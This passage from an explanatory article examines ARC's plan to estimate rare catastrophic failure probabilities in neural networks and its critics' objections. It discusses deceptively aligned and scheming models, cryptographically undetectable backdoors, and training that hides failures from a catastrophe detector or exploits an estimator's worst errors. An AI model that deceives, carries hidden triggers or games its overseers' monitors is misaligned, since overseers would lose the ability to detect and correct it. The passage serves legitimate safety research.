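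The test put only light pressure on the estimator. It ran for 250 training steps on tiny networks, and Wu had tailored the estimator to the task. Wu could also tell that accuracy had fallen at five sizes because accuracy is easy to measure by sampling. If the target had been a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which is too small to measure easily that way, those networks could have looked like successes.

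### Pieces that cannot conspire

ARC hopes to make estimates robust by breaking a network into parts that can't combine to mislead the estimator. Winer explains that examining a model one neuron at a time can't rule out deception. Each neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but deception, like any other complex behaviour, depends on how the neurons interact. The parts must therefore be independent of each other as well as simple.

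Neurons don't meet the second condition. A neuron's behaviour is simple given the previous layer's activations, but it is correlated with the behaviour of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs. Many of ARC's algorithms instead write the final estimate as a combination of terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated. By this Winer means that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no reason to expect one term to be high when another is.

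The benefit is that knowing a small share of the outputs barely moves a deductive estimate, as with the 100 known outputs in Wu's circuit example. Winer's version scores each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The initial estimate of the average score is 0. Hand-picking a million numbers that all score +1 could raise the estimate only to about 0.001, whereas a sampler that treated them as a random sample would return 1.

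This protects the estimate from misleading examples but not from a false assumption. If the unchecked scores were also nearly all +1, the estimate would be badly wrong. Winer accepts that such an estimator can perform terribly, but argues that some heuristic argument must explain any failure of independence, and that adding that argument would correct the estimate. To withstand optimisation, an estimator therefore needs a way to find those arguments.

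### Why ARC wants to watch training

A trained network's weights may not reveal its structure. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that a program can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before, but no efficient observer can learn anything from the new code beyond how it responds to inputs. In the worst case, a network's weights could hide its structure this well, and no efficient analysis of them could recover it.

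ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains what this could mean for misaligned models. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Earlier researchers had shown that, for one kind of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished weights can detect. This limits hand-designed and learned estimators equally, because an efficient estimator that reliably gave different failure probabilities to the ordinary and backdoored models would be such a test.

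It might be easier to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and produces a second function that behaves differently on the trigger but almost identically elsewhere. A defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must work out which.

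With unlimited computation, the defender can win if the two functions disagree on less than a certain fraction of inputs, roughly one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. One winning strategy is to train several new models to imitate the suspect one and check whether most of them disagree with it on the given input. But if the defender has to be efficient, the attacker can make the trigger undetectable under certain cryptographic assumptions.

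Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this cryptographic construction. ARC thinks it much more plausible that the structure of trained networks is hidden in a looser sense, since researchers still understand little of how these networks work. In the cryptographic case, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change. ARC hopes that a record of a neural network's training could serve a similar purpose to the key.

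Knowing how something was chosen can help in estimating its behaviour. Suppose a logical formula has 100 three-variable clauses like those in Neyman's proof. If the formula was chosen at random, a reasonable estimate of the chance that a random assignment makes every clause true is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If someone deliberately chose a formula in which making one particular variable true satisfies every clause, the chance is at least 50%. This pattern is easy to see in the finished formula, but others could be practically impossible to find. Someone who had watched the selection would at least know not to treat the formula as random.

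ARC would start with an estimate suited to random weights and update it as training adds structure. Training selects the final weights with a limited amount of computation, so ARC hopes that a similar amount is enough to track why it selected them. ARC aims to track the correlations that training selected for and treat the rest as random.

Winer gives the example of a model that learns that certain chemicals would make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The explanation would gain the same fact at the same time, so the estimated risk should rise if the model planned to exploit it, even if no human knew the fact.

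The explaining algorithm would also have to keep working while developers train against the estimate. In the earlier example, the training that made A and B always happen together would be part of the record. If the explanation captured this new correlation, the estimate would rise to the true value of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and further training could then reduce the real risk. Otherwise, the estimate would stay at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

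Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the explanation would reliably capture what matters. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objects that scheming may not help a model's performance, so an algorithm that explains only what helps performance could overlook it. In 2025, ARC still expected to accept some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that needed no explanation. Christiano admits that this was worrying, because an estimator might also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained regularities only in data from the outside world.

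Even an exact estimate would depend on the catastrophe detector. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic output once in 10,000 uses, and the detector recognises 99% of these outputs. Training could reduce the detected failures to zero while leaving the others unchanged. The estimated probability would then be zero, which is correct for detected failures, but one use in a million would still produce a catastrophic output. *Returning to ARC* similarly acknowledges that an estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong would not reveal a takeover that the investigation could not detect.

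Christiano thinks finding explanations is less likely than not to prove tractable. He says in the same discussion that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, so it has no full explanation to test whether an estimate would stay accurate under this kind of training.

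## Can the search be learned while the judge stays formal?

A deductive estimator improves only when someone points out structure that it has missed. Nobody could do this by hand for a network with a trillion weights, so ARC wants gradient descent or another learned process to find arguments that identify this structure. People would still write the estimator, which would act as a formal judge. The learned process could influence the estimate only through the arguments it supplied.

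### Arguments as lists of correlations

The simplest concrete case is the sparse method of Christiano and colleagues, in which an argument is a list of correlations to track and the estimator treats all others as zero. The list can include correlations among more than two quantities. The estimator combines two arguments by merging their lists.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal numbers, and the goal is to estimate the average of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The two factors have means 0 and 1, so with an empty list the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The true average is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors. The estimator can discover this if the list contains three entries:

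- the variance of z₂, which is 1;
- the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₂, which the estimator calculates from that variance as 1;
- the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂, which it calculates from the previous covariance, again as 1.

It then adds the last covariance to the product of the means and returns 1. If any of the three entries is missing, the estimate is still 0. A search that adds one entry at a time would therefore produce no improvement until it had added all three.

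The number of possible entries grows quickly with group size. Ten thousand quantities form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can track in full, but about 10²¹ groups of six. Christiano and colleagues note that for large groups, a well-chosen list can reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial. They use the method to illustrate what a heuristic argument can look like, and don't claim that such lists can capture everything important about a realistic network.

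### One explanation for the whole network

Gradient descent makes small changes to continuous numbers, so it is hard to apply to lists of this kind. ARC now wants a learned explanation with its own parameters. In Christiano's 2026 version of the plan, the single estimator G(X | π) becomes a family of estimators Gₘ(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. If X comes from a random network, Gₘ should be accurate even when π is empty. If X comes from a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training added, and π could be about as large as the network.

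The explanation π and the budget m have separate roles. In ARC's example of a circuit whose output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, π would identify the 10 bits, and the estimator would use m to check their 1,024 combinations. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC applies the same division to large networks, where the explanation should capture everything a model has learned and the estimator should work out more of the unstructured detail as m grows.

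A single π should be enough to answer typical questions about the network. For a very specific question that takes n bits to write down, Christiano says the estimator may need another n bits of advice.

ARC stated the training part formally in 2025. A training algorithm and an explaining algorithm receive the same random seed, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, so the explaining algorithm can follow every step of training. If it used as much compute as training did, total compute would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the explaining algorithm has to run from the start of training. Matolcsi pointed out in 2025 that a company that only fine-tunes an older base model might have to train a new one from scratch to use the method.

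ARC has worked out part of this design for the network with one very wide hidden layer, where the coefficients of an approximating polynomial serve as π. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the second-layer weights, so when a training step changes those weights, the explaining algorithm can calculate how the coefficients change. ARC believes the coefficients can be learned in parallel with training.

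### Where a checker makes learned search safe

Learned search is safe when a sound checker must verify every result. A language model might propose a thousand faulty proofs of a theorem, and a proof checker would reject them all. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the model found the proof. If the axioms are true, a false statement has no valid proof, so the checker would reject any attempted proof of one, no matter how the model was trained.

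Neural network verification can use learned search in the same way. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within some limit for every input in a given range. Take ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the limit is 1.5. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier can then branch, or split the problem into cases, here positive x and negative x. In each case, one term is zero and the other is at most 1, so the bound falls to 1, which completes the proof.

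In a larger network, many neurons could be either active or inactive, and how long the proof takes depends on which of them the verifier splits on. Suppose 20 neurons are uncertain but splitting on a particular 5 of them is enough. A verifier that splits on those 5 first has to check 2⁵ = 32 cases. One that starts with the other 15 may have to check 2²⁰, or about a million. A learned model can safely choose the splits because a bad choice only adds cases. The bounds remain valid in each case, and together the cases still cover every input.

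### True arguments can mislead

A heuristic estimator lacks this protection, because true arguments can lead it to a false conclusion. Suppose X is the sum of 100 terms, of which half are 1 and half are −1, so the true sum is 0. With no arguments, the estimator assigns each term an expected value of 0, so it estimates the sum as 0. An argument can reveal a term by calculating it. If the search reveals all the 1s and none of the −1s, the estimate rises to 50. It is now wrong by 50, even though every argument was true and the estimator used each one correctly. A sampling method that treated these 50 terms as a random sample would return 100.

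The damage from cherry-picking depends on the quantity being estimated. If every term were 0.01 or −0.01, revealing the 50 positive ones would raise the estimate by only 0.5. Revealing terms can move the estimate by at most the total amount by which those terms differ from their expected values. Cherry-picking is therefore most dangerous when the quantity is a sum of large, unexplained contributions that nearly cancel.

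One possible remedy is a debate, in which a second search looks for arguments on the other side. Here the opponent would reveal the 50 terms that equal −1, and the estimate would return to 0. This works only because the two sides together can reveal every term. Suppose instead that the sum has a billion terms, of which 60% are 1 and the rest are −1, so its true value is 200 million. If each side can reveal a million terms, one side reveals a million 1s, the other reveals a million −1s, and the estimate is 0. The estimate would also be 0 if the share of 1s were 50% or 70%, so the outcome of the debate gives no information about the true sum.

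Requiring the estimate to fall within provable bounds would not help much either. After the debate, 998 million terms are still unknown, so one can prove only that the sum lies between −998 million and 998 million. In the 100-term example, the 50 revealed terms limit the sum to between 0 and 100. The bad estimate of 50 is in the middle of that range, and the true value is at its edge.

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2022 that cherry-picking can prevent an estimator from settling on a reasonable value in finite time. They also describe a self-referential sentence on which a debate might never end. Roughly, it states that someone can answer any argument for it with arguments that push its estimated probability arbitrarily close to zero. Christiano and colleagues expect every argument for the sentence to provide material for a reply, so the estimate would swing back and forth forever.

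ARC's plan doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process can report that these weights give a high average by chance, but it has no short way to prove this, so the estimator has to accept the report unchecked. ARC considered a version in which the estimator could check its advice, but this would multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which is about a trillion for a large model.

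ARC is willing to skip checking because its accuracy guarantee would cover the whole procedure, averaged over training runs. The guarantee would hold only if the explaining algorithm worked as designed. A faulty one can produce a wrong estimate with no sign of error, whereas a faulty proof search wastes time.

### What the search should optimise

Without a checker, the search's objective matters a lot. Rewarding arguments that lower the estimated risk would encourage cherry-picking. Rewarding agreement with the network's measured behaviour is not enough either, because an argument could consist of just the measurement.

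ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an alternative. Surprise accounting adds the surprise that remains once the estimator has an argument to the surprise contained in the argument itself. The search then looks for the argument with the lowest total. Christiano and colleagues had suggested a rough version in 2022, in which the quality of an explanation π is

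log P − |π|,

where P is the probability that the estimator assigns to the observed fact once it has π, and |π| is the length of π.

Consider a circuit with 20 input bits that always outputs 1. With no argument, each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs has even odds of producing a 1, so the fact that they all do amounts to about a million bits of surprise. Suppose a short argument of 200 bits shows why the output is always 1. Counting one bit for each step of an exhaustive check, the totals are:

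| Argument | Remaining surprise, bits | Length, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Check every input | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Short structural argument | 0 | 200 | 200 |

An exhaustive check proves the fact but explains nothing by this measure, because it replaces one large coincidence with a million small ones.

The measure also penalises cherry-picking. A sum of 100 terms, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, is 0 about 8% of the time, so in the earlier example the surprise of the true answer starts at 3.7 bits. Once the search has revealed fifty 1s, the sum can be 0 only if all the other terms are −1, so the surprise rises to 50 bits. The argument itself adds at least 50 more bits.

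This calculation requires the true sum, so the search can use it only for measurable quantities. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain a network's behaviour during training and use the explanation to predict what it will do in other situations. A search could therefore be scored on common behaviour, but its value for safety would depend on whether the resulting explanation also worked for failures too rare to measure.

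Researchers also have not settled on how to measure the surprise in an argument. Christiano and colleagues concede that length is too crude a measure, because some steps of an argument are less surprising than others. Other possible measures are how much the argument changes the predicted distribution of activations and how much computation it adds.

Winer of ARC thinks the best way to communicate structure is probably some form of compression, and uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data, to show why this is difficult. The game rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about the network, so together they form a very short explanation of it. But using that explanation would mean repeating the entire training run. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to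 run.

### Does a good argument always exist?

The search can succeed only if there is an explanation to find. For this, ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, a name *Returning to ARC* credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that if a mathematical object behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument would make very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. In ARC's version, as Matolcsi describes it, the explanation, written in the right formal language, must also be not much longer than the statement it explains.

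Christiano and colleagues give an example from Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A simple argument from independence puts the chance of any solution at 2.8% for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. But for n = 3 it predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among the numbers up to a million and only about a 5% chance of none in that range. In fact there are none, because solutions for n = 3 would not be independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

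In another case, Christiano and colleagues estimated the total weight of all routes that visit every point in a graph exactly once. They combined an argument about the connections leaving each point with one about the connections entering it. When a few connections had most of the weight, the combined estimate was much worse than one that used neither argument. They traced this to a missed correlation between the two arguments' constraints, since picking the same heavy connection twice means both leaving one point twice and entering another twice. After they corrected for this, the combined estimate was usually significantly better than the estimate from either argument alone.

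Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on their own judgement of what is convincing, because there is no formal estimator to use instead.

Matolcsi finds the principle dubious. The most worrying possible counterexample he mentions is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi concluded in 2025 that ARC was committed to believing that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation that everyone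 had missed.

Even if an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Returning to ARC* describes the bet that explanations can be found quickly enough as much riskier than the bet that they exist. Mathematicians have been able to explain patterns they discovered by hand, so Christiano hopes that gradient descent can likewise find explanations for the patterns it has learned, without needing much more compute.

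But the history of mathematics also provides evidence against this. Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that a prime divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians took many decades to recognise the heuristic argument for this bias. A developer who wants an explanation by the end of a training run could not wait that long.

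### Deciding what to explain

A search with limited compute may also explain the wrong things. Matolcsi argued in 2025 that nobody knew how to direct such a search, a problem that ARC called capacity allocation. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An objective that rewards compact explanations would favour deriving the two facts from one theory. The search might then use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it explained anything related to deception.

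ARC had considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. The search would treat the model and the detector as one network and work backwards from the detector's output to the parts of the model that affect it. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

In the discussion that followed, one defender of the agenda pointed out that ordinary training faces a similar problem. Networks learn to memorise some facts and derive others from general rules, without anyone specifying which. With the right loss function, a search for explanations might learn to make the same choice. Matolcsi replied that the search would also have to cover scheming reliably, without wasting compute on everything else that is irrelevant to the model's performance.

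Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer seems to need capacity allocation. If π has room for all the structure the network has learned, the search doesn't have to choose which behaviours to explain. The remaining choice is which facts about the outside world to take as given.

This answer means we don't have to rank behaviours by importance, but it requires a far more complete explanation. Christiano acknowledges it makes the agenda look much more ambitious. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the questions that matter most, because ARC's formal standard averages the squared error over randomly chosen questions. If the output has a variance of 1 and the budget equals a million runs of the network, the standard allows an average squared error of one in a million. An estimator could meet it by being exactly right on 999,999 questions out of a million and wrong by 1 on the other.

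That last question might be how the model will behave in 2032. Christiano's allowance for extra advice could help, but only if someone thought to ask the question and a search then found the advice.

### Results on trained networks

ARC has not yet demonstrated the full design on a trained network. The closest result in its work on surprise accounting concerns a small model trained to find the largest of k numbers. Other researchers had already proved lower bounds on the model's accuracy. ARC's explanation very roughly follows one of their proofs but approximates the sources of error instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

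The heuristic version has an advantage because it can ignore possibilities that a proof must rule out. If one neuron detects curves, for example, a heuristic argument can assume that no other part of the network cancels its effect until someone points out one that does. The result is evidence that a formal estimator can make good use of an argument about a trained network, but ARC adapted the argument from an existing proof, so the result isn't evidence that gradient descent can find it.

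In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, one reader claims to have explained the AlgZoo networks with a tool that calculates their accuracy from the weights. For the 432-parameter network, the comment reports an accuracy of 0.953019 from both the tool and sampling. Sampling would need roughly 10¹¹ runs to be that precise, so the match may only mean that the tool sorted the same samples into categories and added them up. The code was private when the comment appeared, so other readers could not check the claim.

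Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance at about zero. The plan is specific enough that, if it doesn't work, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

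## Does the bitter lesson count against hand-designed estimators?

ARC's plan depends on people inventing a good estimation rule, and the history of AI gives a well-known reason to doubt such projects. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". It names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

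Sutton describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that uses much more search or learning overtakes the program. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

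The bitter lesson seems to imply that a large enough learned estimator, trained on enough networks, will beat any estimator people derive from probability theory. In ARC's contest, keenanpepper explicitly bet on this, hoping that good data and a scalable architecture would beat a hand-designed formula.

Sutton distinguishes methods that keep improving with more computation from methods that depend on what people know about the subject. This is different from the distinction between written and trained programs, since the 1997 chess program was explicit and learning played little part in it. An explicit estimator could be either kind of method.

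### What the prediction assumes

The prediction assumes that labelled networks are plentiful, that a score can show which estimator is better, and that success means a low average error. The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that the fields in Sutton's essay had goals that were easy to measure, such as winning a game or matching a transcript, and plenty of data.

The contest met all three conditions, yet the direct predictor was 16 times less accurate than covariance propagation, and propagation with learned corrections lost to sampling. keenanpepper also gave the recursion the true means and covariances at every layer. This cut the error from 15 millionths to 0.8 millionths, which beats sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, so the layer-by-layer design could have won if training had produced accurate enough statistics.

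This is only weak evidence against Sutton, whose claim is about the long run. A single entrant can do little training, and formulas have an advantage when the weights are random.

The assumptions about data and scores are much less plausible for safety. Few models are comparable to a frontier model, and brute force can't supply labels for very rare failures. Without those labels, developers can't score competing estimators, so they can't tell whether more training is helping.

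Average performance can also hide serious weaknesses, even in Go, one of Sutton's own examples. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that combines learning with search and plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mainly by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a loop, yet amateurs could beat it. A network that trains against an estimator is in a similar position to the opponent, because it benefits from finding the estimator's worst errors.

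Sutton's argument also works best when the problem stays the same size. A chessboard has always had 64 squares, so a faster computer could search more moves ahead. But neural networks grow as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold and developers build networks that take ten times as much computation to run, the same money buys the same number of runs. So sampling can't detect rarer failures than before, and labelling a collection of full-size networks costs just as much.

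### Does cumulant propagation improve with computation?

People built the mathematics of sums of many random terms into cumulant propagation, along with an assumption that the weights are random. The method contains no facts about language, images or whatever task a network performs. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution and certain invariances, which are comparable pieces of mathematics. Learned estimators often have human knowledge built in too, such as the rule that reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its function.

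Cumulant propagation can also use extra computation by raising the order K of the cumulants it tracks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC's algorithms beat sampling on networks with 4 hidden layers at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

On a given network, though, the advantage shrinks as K rises. Suppose that the squared error is (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers and width n, as ARC conjectures up to a constant. For K of 3 or more, the factorised algorithm takes roughly L²n^K operations, ignoring constants again. Sampling could use these to run the network Ln^(K−2) times, for a squared error of 1/(Ln^(K−2)). Dividing the first error by the second gives

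L^(K+1) / n².

For width 256 and K = 4, this ratio is about 1/2,000 with 2 hidden layers, 1/64 with 4 and 1/2 with 8. ARC's measurements were similar for 2 and 4 layers, but sampling already did better with 8. Raising K by one multiplies the ratio by L, so sampling should do better on any particular network given enough computation.

Sampling is the more general method by Sutton's standard, because it requires no theory of the network and doubling the computation halves its expected squared error at any depth. AIcrowd's report that variations on sampling did best in Phase 1 fits the bitter lesson well, but it supports neither formulas nor trained predictors. The generality of sampling is less useful for rare events.

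The formulas do better relative to sampling when networks are wider. In a reply to keenanpepper, jamesrahenry compared covariance propagation with sampling on random networks, giving both the same amount of arithmetic. The table shows the median ratio of covariance propagation's squared error to sampling's, so covariance propagation is more accurate where the ratio is below 1.

| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
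|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

If developers use cheaper computation mainly to make networks wider, explicit propagation should improve relative to sampling, at least when the weights are random. Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect otherwise, because propagation would also benefit from scale.

### Chess engines kept their explicit search

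A chess engine searches possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. For decades, people wrote this function by hand, awarding points for pieces, king safety and pawn structure. In 2017, AlphaZero learned its evaluation by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same idea, beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess championship in 2019.

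Stockfish's developers responded by changing the evaluation and keeping the search. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, included a small neural network of a kind that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the engine can update the first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate a very large number of positions. Against the previous version, Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In 2024, the developers removed the handwritten evaluation completely in Stockfish 16.1.

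According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Stockfish's network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, yet Stockfish has been the top engine since 2020. The post presents this as a case against the bitter lesson. That seems only partly right, because learning did replace human knowledge in the evaluation, as Sutton would predict, and the part that stayed explicit was search, the other method Sutton recommends.

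An estimator modelled on Stockfish would keep an explicit calculation and learn the parts that people approximate badly. Pepper's corrections to covariance propagation did this, with less success than Stockfish. Stockfish's developers had good labels, because their first networks could learn from the scores the engine's own search gave to positions. Searching further ahead usually gives a more accurate score, and the developers could test whether a new network helped by playing games with it.

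Cumulant propagation with a higher K could supply better labels in the same way on wide, shallow random networks, but a higher K isn't guaranteed to improve the labels on trained networks. For very rare failures, there is also no test equivalent to playing a few thousand games to see which version wins.

### Learned optimisers have not replaced Adam

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights during training. The best-known designed optimiser is Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from a correction in the early steps, it then changes the weight by

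−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since this is a short formula that people wrote, and anyone can measure how well training goes, it looks like an ideal target for the bitter lesson.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to choose the weight changes for another network. It beat Adam and other hand-designed rules on problems like those it had trained on, but the learned optimiser no longer worked when the other network used ReLUs instead of sigmoid activations.

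In 2022, Google researchers trained a much larger version, VeLO, on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). In their tests, VeLO usually trained networks faster than Adam, even after they had tuned Adam's learning rate, but it did worse on networks much larger than those it was trained on. In 2023, Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on an independent benchmark and found that it was no faster than competing designed optimisers and that it needed tuning after all.

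Theory developed by people has since made it possible to train learned optimisers with much less compute. In 2024, Thérien and colleagues used an existing theory of how weight updates should change with a network's width. Their learned optimisers took at most a few hundred GPU-hours to train and often matched or beat VeLO on wide networks.

Muon, the most successful recent challenger to Adam, is also hand-designed. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced it in 2024. It adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Moonshot AI used a version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. No learned optimiser had a comparable published success by January 2026.

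Learned rules have done better in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that a rule discovered by training agents in many environments outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also did well on some benchmarks that were not used to discover it. So the bitter lesson can apply to designed update rules, but learned rules have not replaced them in a decade of attempts, even with plentiful data and a clear score.

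Search can also produce a rule that looks hand-designed. In 2023, Google researchers used a computer to search a huge space of short programs and found Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and can be written in a few readable lines of code.

### ARC would leave most of the work to learning

ARC plans to use gradient descent to find an explanation of each trained network. If this works, people will have to design only the search objective and the rule that turns an explanation into an estimate.

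In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sets a standard for hand-designed estimators that is close to Sutton's. ARC expects to use more computation on its explanations as networks get larger, not to simplify them, and it is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training.

A reader in the same discussion asked what ARC's approach would mean for chess engines. Christiano replied that gradient descent would learn the explanation of a neural network, but people would have to write some of the explanation of a hand-coded algorithm. He conjectured that writing it would not be much harder than designing the algorithm. Explaining Stockfish would presumably require both learned and hand-written explanations.

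Sutton's argument could still apply to the estimation rule. If people write a rule that can use only certain kinds of structure, putting more computation into the explanation won't let the rule use other kinds. Sutton wants people to build in methods of discovery and let those methods make the discoveries. ARC's rule would satisfy this only if it were general enough to use whatever structure gradient descent finds, and ARC has not yet shown that it is on a trained network.

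### Estimators that AI systems write

An AI system can write an estimator's formula, so researchers may not have to choose between a human's formula and a trained predictor. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can check the result with algebra. In February 2026, DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved six of ten research-level mathematics problems, according to most of the experts who assessed its proofs.

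AI systems also wrote some of the best-documented explicit estimators in ARC's contest. 504aldo says that Claude generated every line of code in their Phase 2 entry, while they chose the directions and ran the experiments. The entry used about a quarter of the compute budget, whereas ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this network size. The entry's squared error was about 185 times lower than the starter kit's covariance propagation example. According to a *Phase 1 write-up* on stabilising cumulant propagation, Claude wrote the code and also proposed experiments and drafted the report, all under human direction.

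AI systems can also help examine learned estimators. keenanpepper credits Claude Opus 5 with the measurements showing that the learned attention mechanism, developed over about 90 experiments, was useless.

ARC intends to make much more use of AI assistance, which Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* its researchers already rely on extensively. ARC was hiring an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and compute, and automate ARC's own work as quickly as possible. It also held the contest partly to explore what language models could do. When announcing the contest, ARC said that some of its core problems now seemed open to hill-climbing, or making repeated small improvements to a measurable score.

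This kind of research is easy to automate because it has a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI systems to devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, but the researchers chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. They say it is generally hard to tell whether automation is speeding up alignment research.

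Christiano worries that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. He adds that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. An AI system could improve an estimator for random networks by testing thousands of versions against reference values. But it would have no such values for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a frontier model, so people would need some other reason to believe the result.

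### Designed by people or open to inspection?

If Claude can write a cumulant propagation program, "hand-designed" is a misleading name for what distinguishes it from a trained predictor. The program's estimates are easier to trust because someone can read each step, check its derivation and replace it if it is wrong, and human authorship adds little to that trust.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes roughly this view in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. It encourages entrants to use language models and judges a method by its quality, however the entrant obtained it. ARC is interested in code from a language model if people can decipher it, but less interested in opaque optimised code and finely tuned constants. It asks entrants to label any explanation from a language model that they have not validated.

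Explicit code can fall well short of this. A reader may see every operation in a program and still not know why those operations should produce an accurate answer. Many entrants published no account of their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one participant's scan of 1,405 graded submissions, in which 864 had scored better than the participant's own and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented.

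Inspection can uncover mistakes, as an exchange about 504aldo's entry shows. The entry assumes that part of the fourth-order information in each layer is proportional to the covariances. Another entrant tested this assumption in a different program and found that it held almost exactly in the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo explained that the two programs had measured different quantities. But the challenge also exposed a mistake in the write-up, which had confused the covariances before the ReLU with those after it, and 504aldo corrected the documentation.

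Nobody has explained why the proportionality holds in 504aldo's program. Claude suggested a reason in the code's comments, but 504aldo labels it unvalidated. The write-up lists every fitted constant and its source, so readers can tell which steps follow from ARC's formulas and which rest on measurements of eight networks.

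## Does a learned estimator only move the alignment problem?

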